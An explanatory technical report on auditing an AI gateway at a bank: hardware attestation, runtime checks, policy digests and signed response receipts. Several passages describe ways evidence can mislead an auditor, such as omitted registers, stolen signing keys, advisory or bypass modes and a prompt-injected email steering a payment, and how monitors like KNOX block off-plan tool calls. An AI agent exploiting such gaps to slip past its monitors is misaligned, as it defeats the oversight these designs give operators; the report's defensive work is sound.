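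The bank might run two builds of its gateway on the same virtual machine image, one that redacts account numbers and one that doesn't. Both builds would have the same MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1, and only RTMR3 would differ. The workload selects which registers to copy into its receipt, so the build without redaction can leave out RTMR3. The register comparison then succeeds because it covers only the registers that are present. The auditor would have a genuine quote, a matching key and three matching registers, even though the receipt came from the build without redaction.

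A verifier can prevent this by rejecting any receipt without RTMR3, or by reading RTMR3 from the quote. The problem is smaller on Nitro because one of the three registers AIR requires there is for the application.

Sometimes an attestation doesn't cover the application at all. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own system, which runs customers' containers inside TEEs using a variant of the container manager Kubernetes. Each TEE surrounds a whole machine, and the quote covers only what the machine loaded at launch, before the containers arrived. Two customers' containers on the same machine therefore had the same attestation, even though they ran different code. If a service had released secrets based on that attestation alone, either container could have fetched the other's. The company had to build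 a separate way to prove which container was requesting secrets. An auditor who sees a valid quote from a shared machine should likewise check whether the evidence identifies the gateway running on it.

### The quote is older than the answer

The bank's gateway may have started on 1 June, and the customer asked about their rent on 3 June at 09:12:40. The quote dates from 1 June and contains nothing about the two days in between.

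Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the gateway on 2 June and copies the private key out of its memory. No new component has loaded, so no register changes. The attacker can sign records on any computer, and all seven steps of the platform check will still succeed. Tsyrulnikov accepts that a receipt that passes shows that a key from an attested workload signed the claims, but not that the inference ran at a particular moment.

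Operators can shorten the gap by attesting more often. AgenTrust's cMCP gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours by default and makes a new one whenever it reloads its policy. A day is still a long time for a gateway that may answer thousands of customers an hour.

Some designs bind each response to the attestation quote. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the program that runs an agent's safety filter requests an attestation document for each response. The document contains the measurement and *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), a digest of the input *x* and the response *r*. The hardware signs both, so there is no separate signing key for an attacker to steal.

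*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a similar idea on a small scale with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. The researchers combined the digest of an invented agent record with a fresh nonce and had the chip sign the result in a quote. The freshness check failed when they reused the quote to answer a new nonce, and the signature check failed when they paired the quote with a forged record. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, though it involved no real agent.

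Producing a quote for every answer adds overhead, though *Trusted Model Environment* reduces it by letting one attestation cover a whole batch. The larger weakness is that the hardware doesn't take a new measurement for each quote. It signs the register values it already has, so a gateway that an attacker took over on 2 June can still get a valid quote on 3 June. The attacker has to keep access to the server, which is harder than stealing a key, but an auditor couldn't tell from the quote that the gateway had been compromised.

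### Measuring again while the gateway runs

To notice the attack of 2 June, something has to examine the running software. The MITRE framework divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine TEE, current firmware, debug mode off | At start-up, with fresh evidence later |
| Image | Digests and signatures of the containers, kernel and other software, against an approved list | At start-up and when containers start or change |
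| Runtime | The kernel's internal tables, new processes, outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with expected values and gives each layer a verdict. If any layer fails, the whole machine fails, and the organisation relying on it is supposed to withdraw trust immediately. The runtime layer also allows an "alert", which records unusual behaviour without withdrawing trust, so that operators can learn what is normal before they enforce anything.

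If the attacker opened a command shell on the gateway's machine to copy the key, the runtime layer would fail because the bank had not approved the shell process. Switching off the reports would also cause a failure once no report had arrived for twice the reporting interval (two minutes by default). Each report includes a counter that rises with every report, so nobody can replay an old one. A reboot begins a new session, and no trust carries over from the previous one. Anyone with permission can also request an immediate check, for example after news of a vulnerability.

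The reports would narrow the auditor's gap from days to about a minute. If the gateway passed at 09:12:00 and again at 09:13:00, the answer at 09:12:40 falls between two successful checks. But an attacker who altered a kernel table at 09:12:10 and restored it at 09:12:50 could still escape notice.

The framework can miss attacks even at the moment of a check. Linux's built-in tracing tools can redirect parts of the kernel without changing the tables that the basic checks examine. Spina and colleagues recommend looking for such hooks and require operators to disclose if they don't look for them. The behavioural checks also miss an attacker who keeps to approved processes and connections.

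One drawback is that an outside auditor can't repeat the appraisal later. The appraiser works inside or next to the TEE, and the raw evidence never leaves, partly for privacy and partly because a check may involve gigabytes of memory. The auditor receives only a signed verdict, so they have to include the appraiser in the software whose measurements they check.

The framework is a draft specification open for comment, and its reference implementation is still to come. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, MITRE's announcement of the draft, describes continuous runtime attestation as "largely undefined" today.

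### Graphics chips

Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a quote from the main processor doesn't cover. In February 2026, Tsyrulnikov's team produced an AIR receipt on a machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has its own confidential mode. A verifier had to check the GPU separately, because the receipt would not have shown it if that mode had been off.

The MITRE framework has guidance for GPUs, but does not yet require it. The GPU produces its own report, which chains to the GPU manufacturer's root and shows whether confidential mode is on. The nonce in this report must be derived from the same inputs as the main processor's nonce, by a calculation the appraiser can repeat. Otherwise the bank could combine a good quote from one machine with a good GPU report from another. A server with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports, and the server fails if any of them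 fails.

In the TRACE project, AgenTrust lists the H100 GPU as a supported platform in version 0.1 of the record format, but its newer documentation for cMCP describes GPU support as planned. Siddique wrote in July that the team had tested its verifiers against one genuine AMD report and one genuine Intel quote, and that work on confidential GPUs was still to come.

Whether a bank can get attestation for a model depends on where it gets the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, NVIDIA documents confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four large vendors surveyed offers it through its model API. Google and Amazon sell confidential machines but don't extend them to their hosted models, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names five smaller providers with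 TEE-based inference in production, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, along with a preview from Microsoft's Azure and a design paper from Anthropic. A bank that rents one of the best-known models can therefore attest its own gateway but usually has to trust the vendor about the model.

### Model weights that arrive later

Even when the bank runs the model itself, the measurement usually doesn't include the weights. They can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them before the machine starts would delay every launch, so the measured software loads them afterwards.

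The simplest remedy is for that software to hash the weights as it loads them and sign the digest. *Trusted Model Environment* does this with the key from inside the TEE:

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(weights), nonce).

The hardware attests to the loader, which in turn attests to the weights. AIR's model digest depends on the same chain, and Tsyrulnikov warns that the digest alone doesn't prove that the workload loaded the files it identifies. A badly written loader could copy the digest from a settings file and then load different weights, so the auditor also needs someone to have reviewed that part of the code.

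Spina and colleagues prefer authenticated encryption. The model's owner encrypts the weights so that decryption fails if anyone has changed even a single byte. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds no separate pass over the files. The draft calls this equivalent to hashing at start-up, but that holds for an outsider only if they trust whoever holds the encryption key, because that person can encrypt a different model that also decrypts without error. The draft also recommends recording the resulting digest, which the auditor can compare with the approved model.

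The owner of a model's weights can release the decryption key only to approved software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, which Siddique wrote in September, explains one proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of acceptable serving software. A key service sends the server a single-use challenge, and the server replies with a quote that covers the challenge and a temporary public key. If the quote passes, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its permission regularly, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving and erase the key.

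In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. Both quotes were synthetic, so this tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The proposal is more useful to the model's owner than to an auditor. It keeps the weights away from unapproved software, but approved software that holds the key could still answer a customer with some other model, so the auditor also needs the digest of the weights that handled the request.

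Other parts of a workload, besides the weights, can also be loaded after launch. The IETF draft *SEAT Use Cases* notes that an agent's choice of model, tools and prompt template can all change without any change to the program itself, and usually change more often than the platform does. The measured code therefore has to record each of these separately, along with the policy.

### Are records without special hardware worth having?

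Some designers deliberately leave out the hardware. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a small signed receipt that contains a digest of the request, the model's name, the policy identifiers and an outcome such as "allowed" or "blocked". Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it offline. The draft requires no TEE, and any company with a web server could adopt it.

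The *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another draft posted with the IETF, argues more directly for software signatures. Each signature takes 0.785 milliseconds and requires no change to the software that serves the model and no trust in a chip maker's certificates. The draft describes the system as already in production and notes in its introduction that hardware attestation works only on particular chips.

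According to AgenTrust's documentation, such records prove too little to an outsider. If an ordinary program checks the policy's digest, an administrator who controls the operating system can swap the policy and defeat the check. Malicious code in the same process can change a "deny" to an "allow" before anything is signed. Whoever holds the signing key can also rewrite the history afterwards, as with signed logs.

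Chueayen concedes much of this, stating in the draft that a valid receipt doesn't establish that the named model ran or when the receipt was created. Chueayen refers readers to platform attestation to establish that the model ran, and describes AIR as answering a different question. So the two camps agree about what a software signature proves and mostly disagree about whether that is enough to be useful.

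Whether a record needs attestation depends on what the outsider suspects. If the customer's phone stores a signed receipt at 09:12, the bank can't later change its account without contradicting its own signature. This doesn't require a TEE, and AgenTrust's point about rewriting history applies only to records that never left the bank's control. But if the auditor suspects that the bank's software signed something false at 09:12, the customer's copy doesn't help, because it contains the same false statement. Addressing that suspicion requires a link between the signing key and reviewed code, which holds only if the chip and its firmware are sound and nobody with physical access has attacked the machine.

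The hardware version is worth the extra work for the bank because the auditor wants evidence that doesn't rely on the bank. A company that only needs to settle disputes with its customers could reasonably start with software signatures, provided it hands over the receipts at the time.

An auditor can't tell from a format's name which kind of record they have received. AIR allows a workload to sign receipts without key binding, as long as nobody presents them as proof of a TEE. cMCP can also run in a software mode, which produces a signed record without hardware proof. In June, according to the original *cMCP* documentation, the gateway fell back to this mode automatically when it found no suitable hardware. The newer version won't start unless someone has deliberately switched on developer mode.

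## How is the policy version tied to the execution?

The bank probably changes its policy more often than its gateway software. Version 8 might arrive a month after version 7, with the same program reading new files. The program's measurement can then stay the same while the rules change, so the policy needs its own link to the execution. The gateway can sign a label, compute a digest of the rules it applies, or have the hardware attest to the rules before the gateway handles any requests.

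### Labels and digests

A signed label, such as the policy version in an AIR receipt, is the weakest of these. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that nobody can check the label against anything, so the signature only stops an outsider from changing the version from "7" to "6" in a stored receipt.

A digest is better, but it matters which bytes the gateway hashes. Suppose a deployment tool copies the version 7 files to the server's disk while the gateway still has version 6 in memory. If the gateway hashes the files on disk, it will record version 7's digest while applying version 6.

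RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype, avoids this problem. As Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, explains, each policy in the prototype consists of its source text and a descriptor:

descriptor = (identifier, version, SHA-256(source)).

The evaluator, the code that applies the rules, reads the same bytes that the prototype hashed, so a caller can't run one policy and attach the descriptor of another. The bank could still label two different policies "7" by mistake, but their digests would differ.

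Beshane tested this with a single policy made of text patterns. The prototype also relies on its own program being genuine, because an administrator who replaces that program can make the replacement sign any digest.

The digest has to cover everything that affects a decision. In DefenseClaw, a security gateway for AI agents, operators can change the policy by editing either the rules or a separate data file, according to Cisco's *Hot reload*. If the bank kept its account-number patterns in such a data file and hashed only the rules, somebody could empty the data file without changing the digest. In cMCP, the digest covers the whole bundle of policy files, but the list of approved tools is in another file, so an auditor needs a second digest for it.

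### Attesting to the policy before the first call

AgenTrust's cMCP gateway addresses the administrator who replaces the program. An AI agent sends its tool calls to cMCP instead of sending them directly to the tools. *cMCP* describes four steps:

1. At start-up, the gateway measures its installed code, its policy bundle and its configuration, and ties the result to a hardware attestation. It accepts no tool calls until this is done.
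2. A policy engine inside the TEE evaluates each call against the operator's rules. The operator writes these in Cedar, a language for authorization rules, and each decision is allow, deny or redact.
3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log in which each entry depends on the one before.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record that contains the policy digest and the latest state of the log.

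On AMD and Intel TEEs, the digest from step 1 goes into the quote's data field. As with the public key, the hardware copies the digest without checking it, so a modified gateway could put the approved policy's digest there and apply different rules. The auditor therefore also has to check the hardware's measurement of the software that computed the digest.

AgenTrust has narrowed its description of step 1. In June, *cMCP* placed the policy measurement before any code ran. The current documentation places it before the first tool call. This is more plausible because the gateway's code has to run to measure the policy.

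cMCP can also use a TPM chip, and AgenTrust rates this option "medium" where it rates the AMD and Intel TEEs "high". A TPM can attest to what a machine loaded, but it doesn't hide the gateway's memory from an administrator, who could change a decision there. If the operator leaves cMCP to detect the hardware automatically, it tries a TPM before Intel's TDX, so a bank that wants TDX should select it by name. In July, Siddique wrote that the team had not yet validated its TPM verifier against genuine hardware evidence.

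A TEE protects the gateway from the administrator, but not from other software inside the same TEE. At the bank, the model and its serving code run alongside the gateway, so a flaw in the serving code could give an attacker access to the policy engine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that uses the privilege levels in AMD's hardware to separate software inside a TEE. Agents and models run at the lowest level, and the component that enforces policy runs above them, where they can't alter it. The user submits a policy with each task, and Omega's log links each output to its input and policy.

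The table shows which problems each method deals with at the bank.

| Problem | Signed label | Digest of the rules the evaluator read | Policy attested inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits a stored record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A server applies version 6 but copies the label "7" | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| An administrator swaps the policy files before a restart | Missed | Detected | Detected |
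| An administrator replaces the gateway program | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the hardware's measurement covers the program |
| An administrator changes a decision in the gateway's memory | Missed | Missed | Prevented |
| An attacker takes over the running gateway through a bug | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The digest helps only if the auditor knows which digest the bank approved. cMCP's checking tool accepts the approved digest as an optional input. An auditor who leaves it out learns which policy the gateway loaded but not whether it was the approved version. The approved version may still contain badly written rules.

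### Why the record needs the enforcement mode

A policy digest identifies the rules but not what the gateway does when a call breaks them. In cMCP's advisory mode, denied calls still go ahead, so an auditor would be wrong to count "deny" entries in its log as blocked calls.

The policy digest can't reveal this mistake, because cMCP keeps the mode in its configuration file, not in the policy bundle. The current version measures the configuration too, so changing the mode should change what the hardware attests to. But a changed digest shows only that something in the configuration changed, such as the mode or a network address.

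The mode therefore needs its own readable field, which TRACE provides. The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* sets this field to "enforce", while cMCP calls the same setting "enforcing", so software that compares the two values exactly could treat them as different modes.

In Microsoft's *MCP governance*, the policy file itself contains the line `mode: enforce`, so a digest of the file covers the mode as well as the rules. This is simpler for an auditor, but an engineer who switches to another mode for an hour creates a new version of the policy, which the bank would have to approve or explain.

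Some tools produce policy digests without handling requests. OpenClaw, an agent platform, has a command that compares an agent's settings with written requirements. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* shows that the output contains an "attestation" with the time of the check and digests of the policy and the settings. But according to *Policy*, also from OpenClaw, the command doesn't enforce the policy on tool calls when requests arrive. The digests are evidence about the settings at the time of the check, but an auditor could easily mistake them for evidence of enforcement.

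### Changing from version 7 to version 8

Suppose version 8 of the bank's policy also requires the gateway to redact the names of people the customer pays. The bank activates it at 18:00:00 on 1 September. At 17:59:58 a customer asks which account their rent comes out of, and the gateway allows the question under version 7. At 18:00:03 the model finishes a draft answer that includes the landlord's name. The gateway now has to check the draft, and the bank must already have decided whether version 7 or version 8 applies.

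One option is to apply the policy version in force when a request arrives until that request is finished. *Policy Bundles*, the documentation of one agent runtime, describes a restart that can have this effect because it waits for requests in progress to finish before the new policy takes over. The customer's answer would then go out with the landlord's name in it, three seconds after the bank had forbidden this.

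The other option is to use whichever version is active at each decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system for authorizing the actions of company AI agents that works this way. The policy version and the time of evaluation are inputs to every decision. A live request uses the active policy, while a later replay uses the policy from the time of the original request. Under this rule, the gateway would check the question against version 7 and the answer against version 8, and redact the name.

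The second option seems better for a redaction rule, because the harm occurs when the answer leaves the bank. But it can go wrong when the two versions divide the work differently. If version 7 checked the answer for signs of fraud and version 8 checked the question instead, a request that spanned the change would skip the fraud check. For a payment with several steps, it may be safer to finish under the old version or start again under the new one.

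The auditor can work with either choice, provided the records settle four points:

- The policy behind each decision: The record needs a separate entry for the question and the answer, each with its outcome, time and policy digest.
- The quote for that policy: cMCP attests again after a reload. The quote from before the change contains version 7's digest, so it can't support a decision made under version 8.
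- The bank's rule for requests in progress: This belongs in the policy or the measured configuration. Otherwise the bank could choose whichever rule suited it after a complaint.
- The moment of loading: Ten servers may load version 8 at ten slightly different times.

Developers can easily get the first of these wrong. If the gateway looks up the current policy when it signs the record at 18:00:03, it will attach version 8's digest to the decision it made under version 7. The policy engine should instead return the digest with the decision. Microsoft's *Policy distribution and registries*, a design document for an agent governance toolkit, takes this approach. Each decision event carries the digest of the loaded bundle and its position in a log, and auditors can check a signed description of the bundle offline.

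If a policy changes mid-session, a session record with only one policy digest can't identify the policy behind every call. cMCP's record has one digest, which its documentation defines as that of the policy bundle loaded at start-up. cMCP avoids the problem by default because it reloads policies only if the operator sets a reload interval. It won't start if the operator sets an interval and also pins the gateway to one policy digest, presumably because a reload could bring in a different policy. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 pins each log to one policy digest, and each signed batch of records covers only one policy.

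### When the new policy fails to load

At 18:00:00 the bank's deployment tool may report that it has sent version 8 to all ten servers, but one server could still reject the new files because of a typing error. A DefenseClaw gateway whose reload fails can keep serving requests with the old policy in memory. Rivano's *Hot-reload policy without dropping connections* describes a similar design, in which the gateway checks the new file first and keeps the old policy if it finds a mistake.

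This is sensible, because the alternative might be a gateway with no rules at all. But it means that the bank can publish version 8 while the tenth server keeps applying version 7 for days. Neither the deployment tool's report nor a label copied from shared settings shows this. If the gateway takes the digest from the rules in memory, that server's records will still contain b46c…02, the digest of version 7, and the auditor will see the difference.

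The bank can reduce the risk by trying version 8 before activating it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest re-running old cases against the new policy and listing the ones whose outcome changes. They also describe a "shadow mode", in which a new rule runs before it takes effect. During such a trial the gateway makes two decisions about each request, so the record has to show which one the gateway acted on.

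### KNOX: a policy for each prompt

In the bank example, one policy governs every customer. If that policy allows payments in general, compliance with it doesn't show that a particular customer asked for a particular payment. If the assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions to send £900 to a stranger (an attack called prompt injection), the payment may still comply with version 7 of the policy.

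KNOX, a prototype from October 2026, derives a policy from each user's prompt. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) designed it for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before release. One model, the planner, reads the prompt and lists the tool calls that the task should need, in order and with their parameters. KNOX combines this list with the applicable regulations, the operating-system functions that the tools require, and conditions for stopping to form a policy manifest. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task and may read untrusted web pages or emails.

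Software inside the TEE signs the manifest together with the inputs behind it:

Sign("APMAtt", *H*(*p*, *C*, *R*, *T*, *Γ*)),

where *p* is the prompt, *C* the list of what each tool needs, *R* the regulations, *T* the expected tool calls and *Γ* the checks to apply. The operator can't later substitute a more permissive manifest, because the signature would no longer match. An auditor can also see which prompt the manifest came from, which the digest of a general policy can't show.

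KNOX signs each check separately. The signature covers the proposed action, the expected action, the checks that applied and the verdict, "allow" or "block". A reference monitor allows a tool call only if its digest equals the digest of the expected call at that position. If the expected call is a payment to the landlord, a payment to a stranger has a different digest, so the monitor blocks it.

The KNOX evaluation used Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, with three open-weight models as executors. Its 333 tools came from a prompt injection benchmark and were converted into functions that return placeholder answers. The monitor blocked every attempted departure from the plan and allowed every expected call. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because a departure is defined as a call whose digest doesn't match.

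Results were less even for the regulations, where KNOX asks another language model to judge whether sending personal data complies with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA):

| Executor model | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

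With Gemma, almost a fifth of the forbidden disclosures got through, and KNOX would have validly signed those verdicts too. The signature identifies the judge model, the question it received and its answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was right. That depends on the judge's accuracy, which Duddu and colleagues measured but could not prove.

Producing and attesting a manifest added about 4.5 milliseconds to planning that took between 4.6 and 37.7 seconds. All the checks together added at most 0.42% to the time the models took. These figures exclude the overhead of running the models inside TEEs, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

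Exact matching also restricts what an assistant can do. If the customer asked it to pay the amount on their latest bill, the planner couldn't list that amount before the executor had read the bill. The placeholder tools provide little evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, and argue that in a sandbox the share of blocked actions is itself useful to a regulator. A bank serving paying customers would probably be less willing to accept such blocks.

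### Loaded, evaluated, enforced and unavoidable

The conclusion that the bank followed its policy combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence. An auditor may draw that conclusion just from reading "policy 7" in a record.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be true while the bank's rule still fails |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway loaded version 7 | The policy digest in a valid quote | A debugging setting makes the gateway skip the policy engine |
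| The engine evaluated this answer under version 7 | A signed decision with the policy digest and a digest of the draft | The gateway is in advisory mode |
| The gateway enforced the decision | The enforcement mode, reviewed gateway code and a digest of the redacted answer | The model has another route to the customer |
| No route led around the gateway | Evidence about the network and the operating system | The policy itself is badly written |

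KNOX shows how hard it can be to prove that a policy was enforced, not just evaluated. For each prompt, it sets operating system filters that are supposed to block every function the executor isn't permitted to use. The signed manifest lists the permitted functions, but the hardware quote covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote alone therefore can't prove that KNOX installed the filters. They propose adding the installed filters to one of the TEE's registers, but leave this for future work. Until then, a verifier has to rely on having reviewed the code that installs them.

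The fourth claim needs evidence from outside the gateway. Microsoft's MCP proxy, for example, intercepts only the messages that call tools and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged, so its log could be accurate about every tool call and contain nothing about the rest. KNOX's reference monitor has a similar limit, because it checks a tool call before the tool runs but doesn't monitor what the tool does afterwards. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped all the forbidden operations that passed through it, but only 48% of those that came from inside a running tool. With the operating-system filters also on, KNOX stopped all of them.

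## How is the returned result tied to the record?

A record with one "request digest" and one "response digest" is ambiguous unless its format specifies which text each digest covers. For example, a customer uses a bank's app to ask which account their rent comes out of. The bank's gateway adds instructions and account details to the question and sends this longer request to the model. The model drafts an answer, which the gateway redacts and returns to the app. The request digest could cover either the original question or the longer request, and the response digest could cover either the draft or the redacted answer.

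The response digest has to cover the redacted answer, because that is the only version the customer has. If the customer forwards the answer to the auditor, the auditor can recompute the digest, using the salt if there is one, and look for a match. If the gateway had hashed the unredacted draft instead, a genuine answer would fail this check.

But a digest of the redacted answer doesn't show that the gateway redacted anything, since the model might have written "account ********" itself. The record also needs a digest of the model's draft. The auditor can then ask the bank for the archived draft, confirm that it matches this digest, and see that the account number is in the draft but not in the answer. If the record's decision is "redact" but the two texts are identical, the gateway was probably in advisory mode.

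The draft's digest needs its own salt. Anyone who checks the answer needs the answer's salt, and if the bank had used the same salt for the draft, that person could guess the eight missing digits. But with separate salts, the two digests differ even when the texts are the same, so the auditor has to see the draft to find out whether anything changed.

### Recording what the gateway changed

Even with both texts, an auditor has to work out what the gateway was trying to do. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, proposes a small signed statement for this. Doğru wrote the draft for gateways that stand between automated clients and databases, but the bank's gateway does much the same job. For the rent question, the statement might be:

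```
{"v": "transformation-evidence/1",
 "disclosure": "sha256:41d7…",
 "request": "sha256:93e7…",
 "policy": {"id": "7", "decision": "redact"},
 "classes": [{"class": "account-number",
              "action": "mask", "count": 1}]}
```

The "disclosure" digest identifies the evidence record for this answer, so nobody can attach the statement to another. Each entry under "classes" gives a type of protected value, what the gateway did to it and how many times. The action here is "mask" because the gateway replaced the number with asterisks. Doğru uses "redact" only for removing a value altogether. The other actions are "tokenize", "truncate" and "none", which means a protected value went out unchanged.

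The statement can't contain the values themselves, so the bank can share it more freely than the draft. An auditor could also use the counts to spot problems across many answers. If the gateway masked 400 account numbers a day in May and none in June, a pattern in the policy has probably stopped working.

Doğru describes the statement as the gateway operator's own claim that the gateway changed the data, unverified until somebody checks the disclosed text. The statement also covers only the types of value that the policy recognizes. If the model spelled out an account number in words and the policy matched only digits, the count would be zero. A masked value can still leak through other questions. Someone holding the customer's unlocked phone could ask whether the account number ends in 7, and a truthful "yes" would reveal the last digit without containing a number for the gateway to mask.

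One gateway, Conarium, implements the draft and has run at one site since July 2026. Its receipts include the masking counts.

Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) instead uses a "redaction receipt" that keeps the SHA-256 hash of the original value. This works for a long, unpredictable value such as a password key, but not for an eight-digit account number. The bank would therefore do better to combine Doğru's counts with a salted digest of the whole draft.

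### AEX: a signed object inside the response

The draft's digest is more convincing if the gateway isn't the only party vouching for it. If the bank rents its model from another company, that company can sign the draft's digest and the gateway can sign the change. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes an extension to existing language-model APIs that works this way.

Guan is motivated by the market in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. An audit by Zhang and colleagues, which Guan cites, identified 17 of these services in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a test of the model's identity. With AEX, a client that accepts only the official provider's key would notice a reseller that couldn't supply that provider's signature.

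The client turns AEX on by adding `"attestation": true` to an ordinary request. It can also mark attestation as required, in which case a server that can't provide it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The response is unchanged except for an added `attestation` object. To verify the response, the client removes that object, converts the rest to canonical JSON, adds a fixed label in front, computes the SHA-256 digest and compares it with the signed digest.

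The request needs more care, because proxies between the client and the model often add fields such as tracking identifiers. Guan lets the client choose whether the request digest covers all fields, all except those the client names, or only those it names. With the last option, the digest also records which named fields were missing. If the bank names the "tools" field but leaves it out of the request, a proxy can't add tools undetected.

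Some changes are legitimate, and AEX has signed receipts for these. For the redacted answer, the chain would be:

1. The model provider signs a digest of the draft, together with the request digest.
2. The bank's gateway redacts the draft and signs a receipt that links the draft's digest to the redacted answer's digest.
3. The gateway verifies both signatures, puts the receipts into the final attestation and signs that too.

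The customer's app can check all of this without seeing the draft. The gateway also can't invent a draft afterwards, as it could if it alone had signed both digests. But the chain doesn't show that the change was correct. A gateway that removed the landlord's name but left the account number in place could still produce a valid chain.

The bank also has a privacy problem. AEX doesn't salt its digests of complete responses, and the final attestation contains the draft's digest, so someone could guess the missing digits and check each guess against that digest. Guan advises operators to consider which digests they expose.

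Guan built a prototype and tested it with 29 unit tests, 25 integration tests and 6 browser tests, all of which passed. The integration tests included altered requests, altered responses and streams that stopped early. A benchmark then ran five successful scenarios 20 times each:

| Scenario | Median time for the client | Median time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 2.287 ms | 0.495 ms |
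| Request rewritten by two proxies | 2.609 ms | 0.952 ms |
| Response rewritten on the way back | 2.225 ms | 0.710 ms |
| Stream with signed checkpoints | 243.371 ms | 0.843 ms |
| Rewritten stream | 243.028 ms | 1.491 ms |

The streams took longer because Guan inserted two pauses of 120 milliseconds to make the steps visible. Everything ran on one computer, with a simple simulator in place of a language model. The results suggest that verification takes very little time compared with the seconds a model takes to write an answer, but they don't show how AEX would perform across a real network or with software from several companies.

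AEX doesn't need a TEE, and anyone whose key the client trusts can sign.

### Phala's gateway receipts

Phala, the TEE-based provider caught up in the OpenRouter breaches, already issues receipts for individual responses. Its gateway runs in a TEE and forwards requests to models on other confidential servers. In May, the README for Dstack-TEE's *private-ai-gateway*, an open-source version of the gateway, still called it a developer preview, though receipts and streaming both worked.

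Each receipt contains a log of events, and according to Phala's *Receipt*, five of the seven event types carry a digest. An earlier edition of Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* explains the four most relevant ones:

| Event | Text that the digest covers |
|---|---|
| `request.received` | The request as the gateway received it |
| `request.forwarded` | The request that the gateway sent to the model provider |
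| `response.received` | The provider's response before the gateway processed it |
| `response.returned` | The final response that went to the customer |

These correspond to the bank's four texts, but the receipt format has no field for a policy or a decision. If the digests of the received and returned responses differ, an auditor knows the gateway changed the response, but the change could be a redaction or just new formatting.

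According to the current edition of Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, a verified receipt proves that a key belonging to the attested gateway signed it, that the set of keys matches the attestation report, and that the exact request and response match their digests. The receipt also records the result of the gateway's check on the model provider, and the gateway refuses to forward a request if that check fails. Phala's *Verify a Response* adds that an event in the log is only the gateway's assertion. To confirm the check on the model provider, a customer must fetch a separate document containing the provider's attestation evidence, and its coverage varies by provider.

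Comparing digests is easy, but Phala warns that it verifies neither the signature nor the attestation. Miller reports that the breached server ran in a bypass mode. A customer who compared only the digests could have found a match on that server without ever checking its attestation.

The customer also needs the exact bytes of the response. Text copied from a chat window isn't enough, because the response digest also covers the formatting around the words. The client software therefore has to compute the digests as the response comes in. Phala's *TypeScript SDK* does this, but by default it keeps only the latest 32 exchanges and loses them when the program closes. Phala's server releases a receipt only to someone using the same API key as the original request. If a complaint might take months to arrive, the bank's app should save each receipt and response at the time.

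### Streaming

Most chat assistants show an answer while the model is still generating it. The gateway can update a SHA-256 calculation as each piece goes out, but the digest isn't final until the last byte, so a signed record of the whole response can't exist when the customer sees the first word.

In the simplest solution, the gateway waits for the complete draft, applies the policy, signs the record and then sends everything. *Streaming Signing*, a guide to the JACS signing library for AI agents, recommends either this or signing each piece individually. Waiting for the complete draft suits redaction, because the gateway can examine the whole text. But if the model takes eight seconds to write an answer, the customer sees none of it during that time.

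Signing in pieces avoids the wait. Separate signatures aren't enough, though, because somebody could drop or reorder the pieces without breaking any signature. AEX links them in a chain. In outline, with *r* as the request digest and *Hᵢ* as a digest of piece number *i* and its contents:

*chain₀* = SHA-256(label ‖ *r*)

*chainᵢ* = SHA-256(*chainᵢ₋₁* ‖ *Hᵢ*).

If the proxies have changed the request, the first step also includes the digest of the changed version. Each value depends on all the pieces before it, so changing the third piece changes every later value. The server can sign a checkpoint after any piece, covering everything up to that point, and it signs the last value at the end. If the connection fails after a valid checkpoint, the client can report that the stream stopped early and that its text is genuine up to the checkpoint. Without a checkpoint, the client has only unsigned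 text.

The bank can't use checkpoints, however, because Guan forbids them whenever somebody has rewritten the output. The model provider's checkpoint would cover the draft, including the account number, but the customer would have a different text. A redacted stream in AEX therefore gets one signature, at the end.

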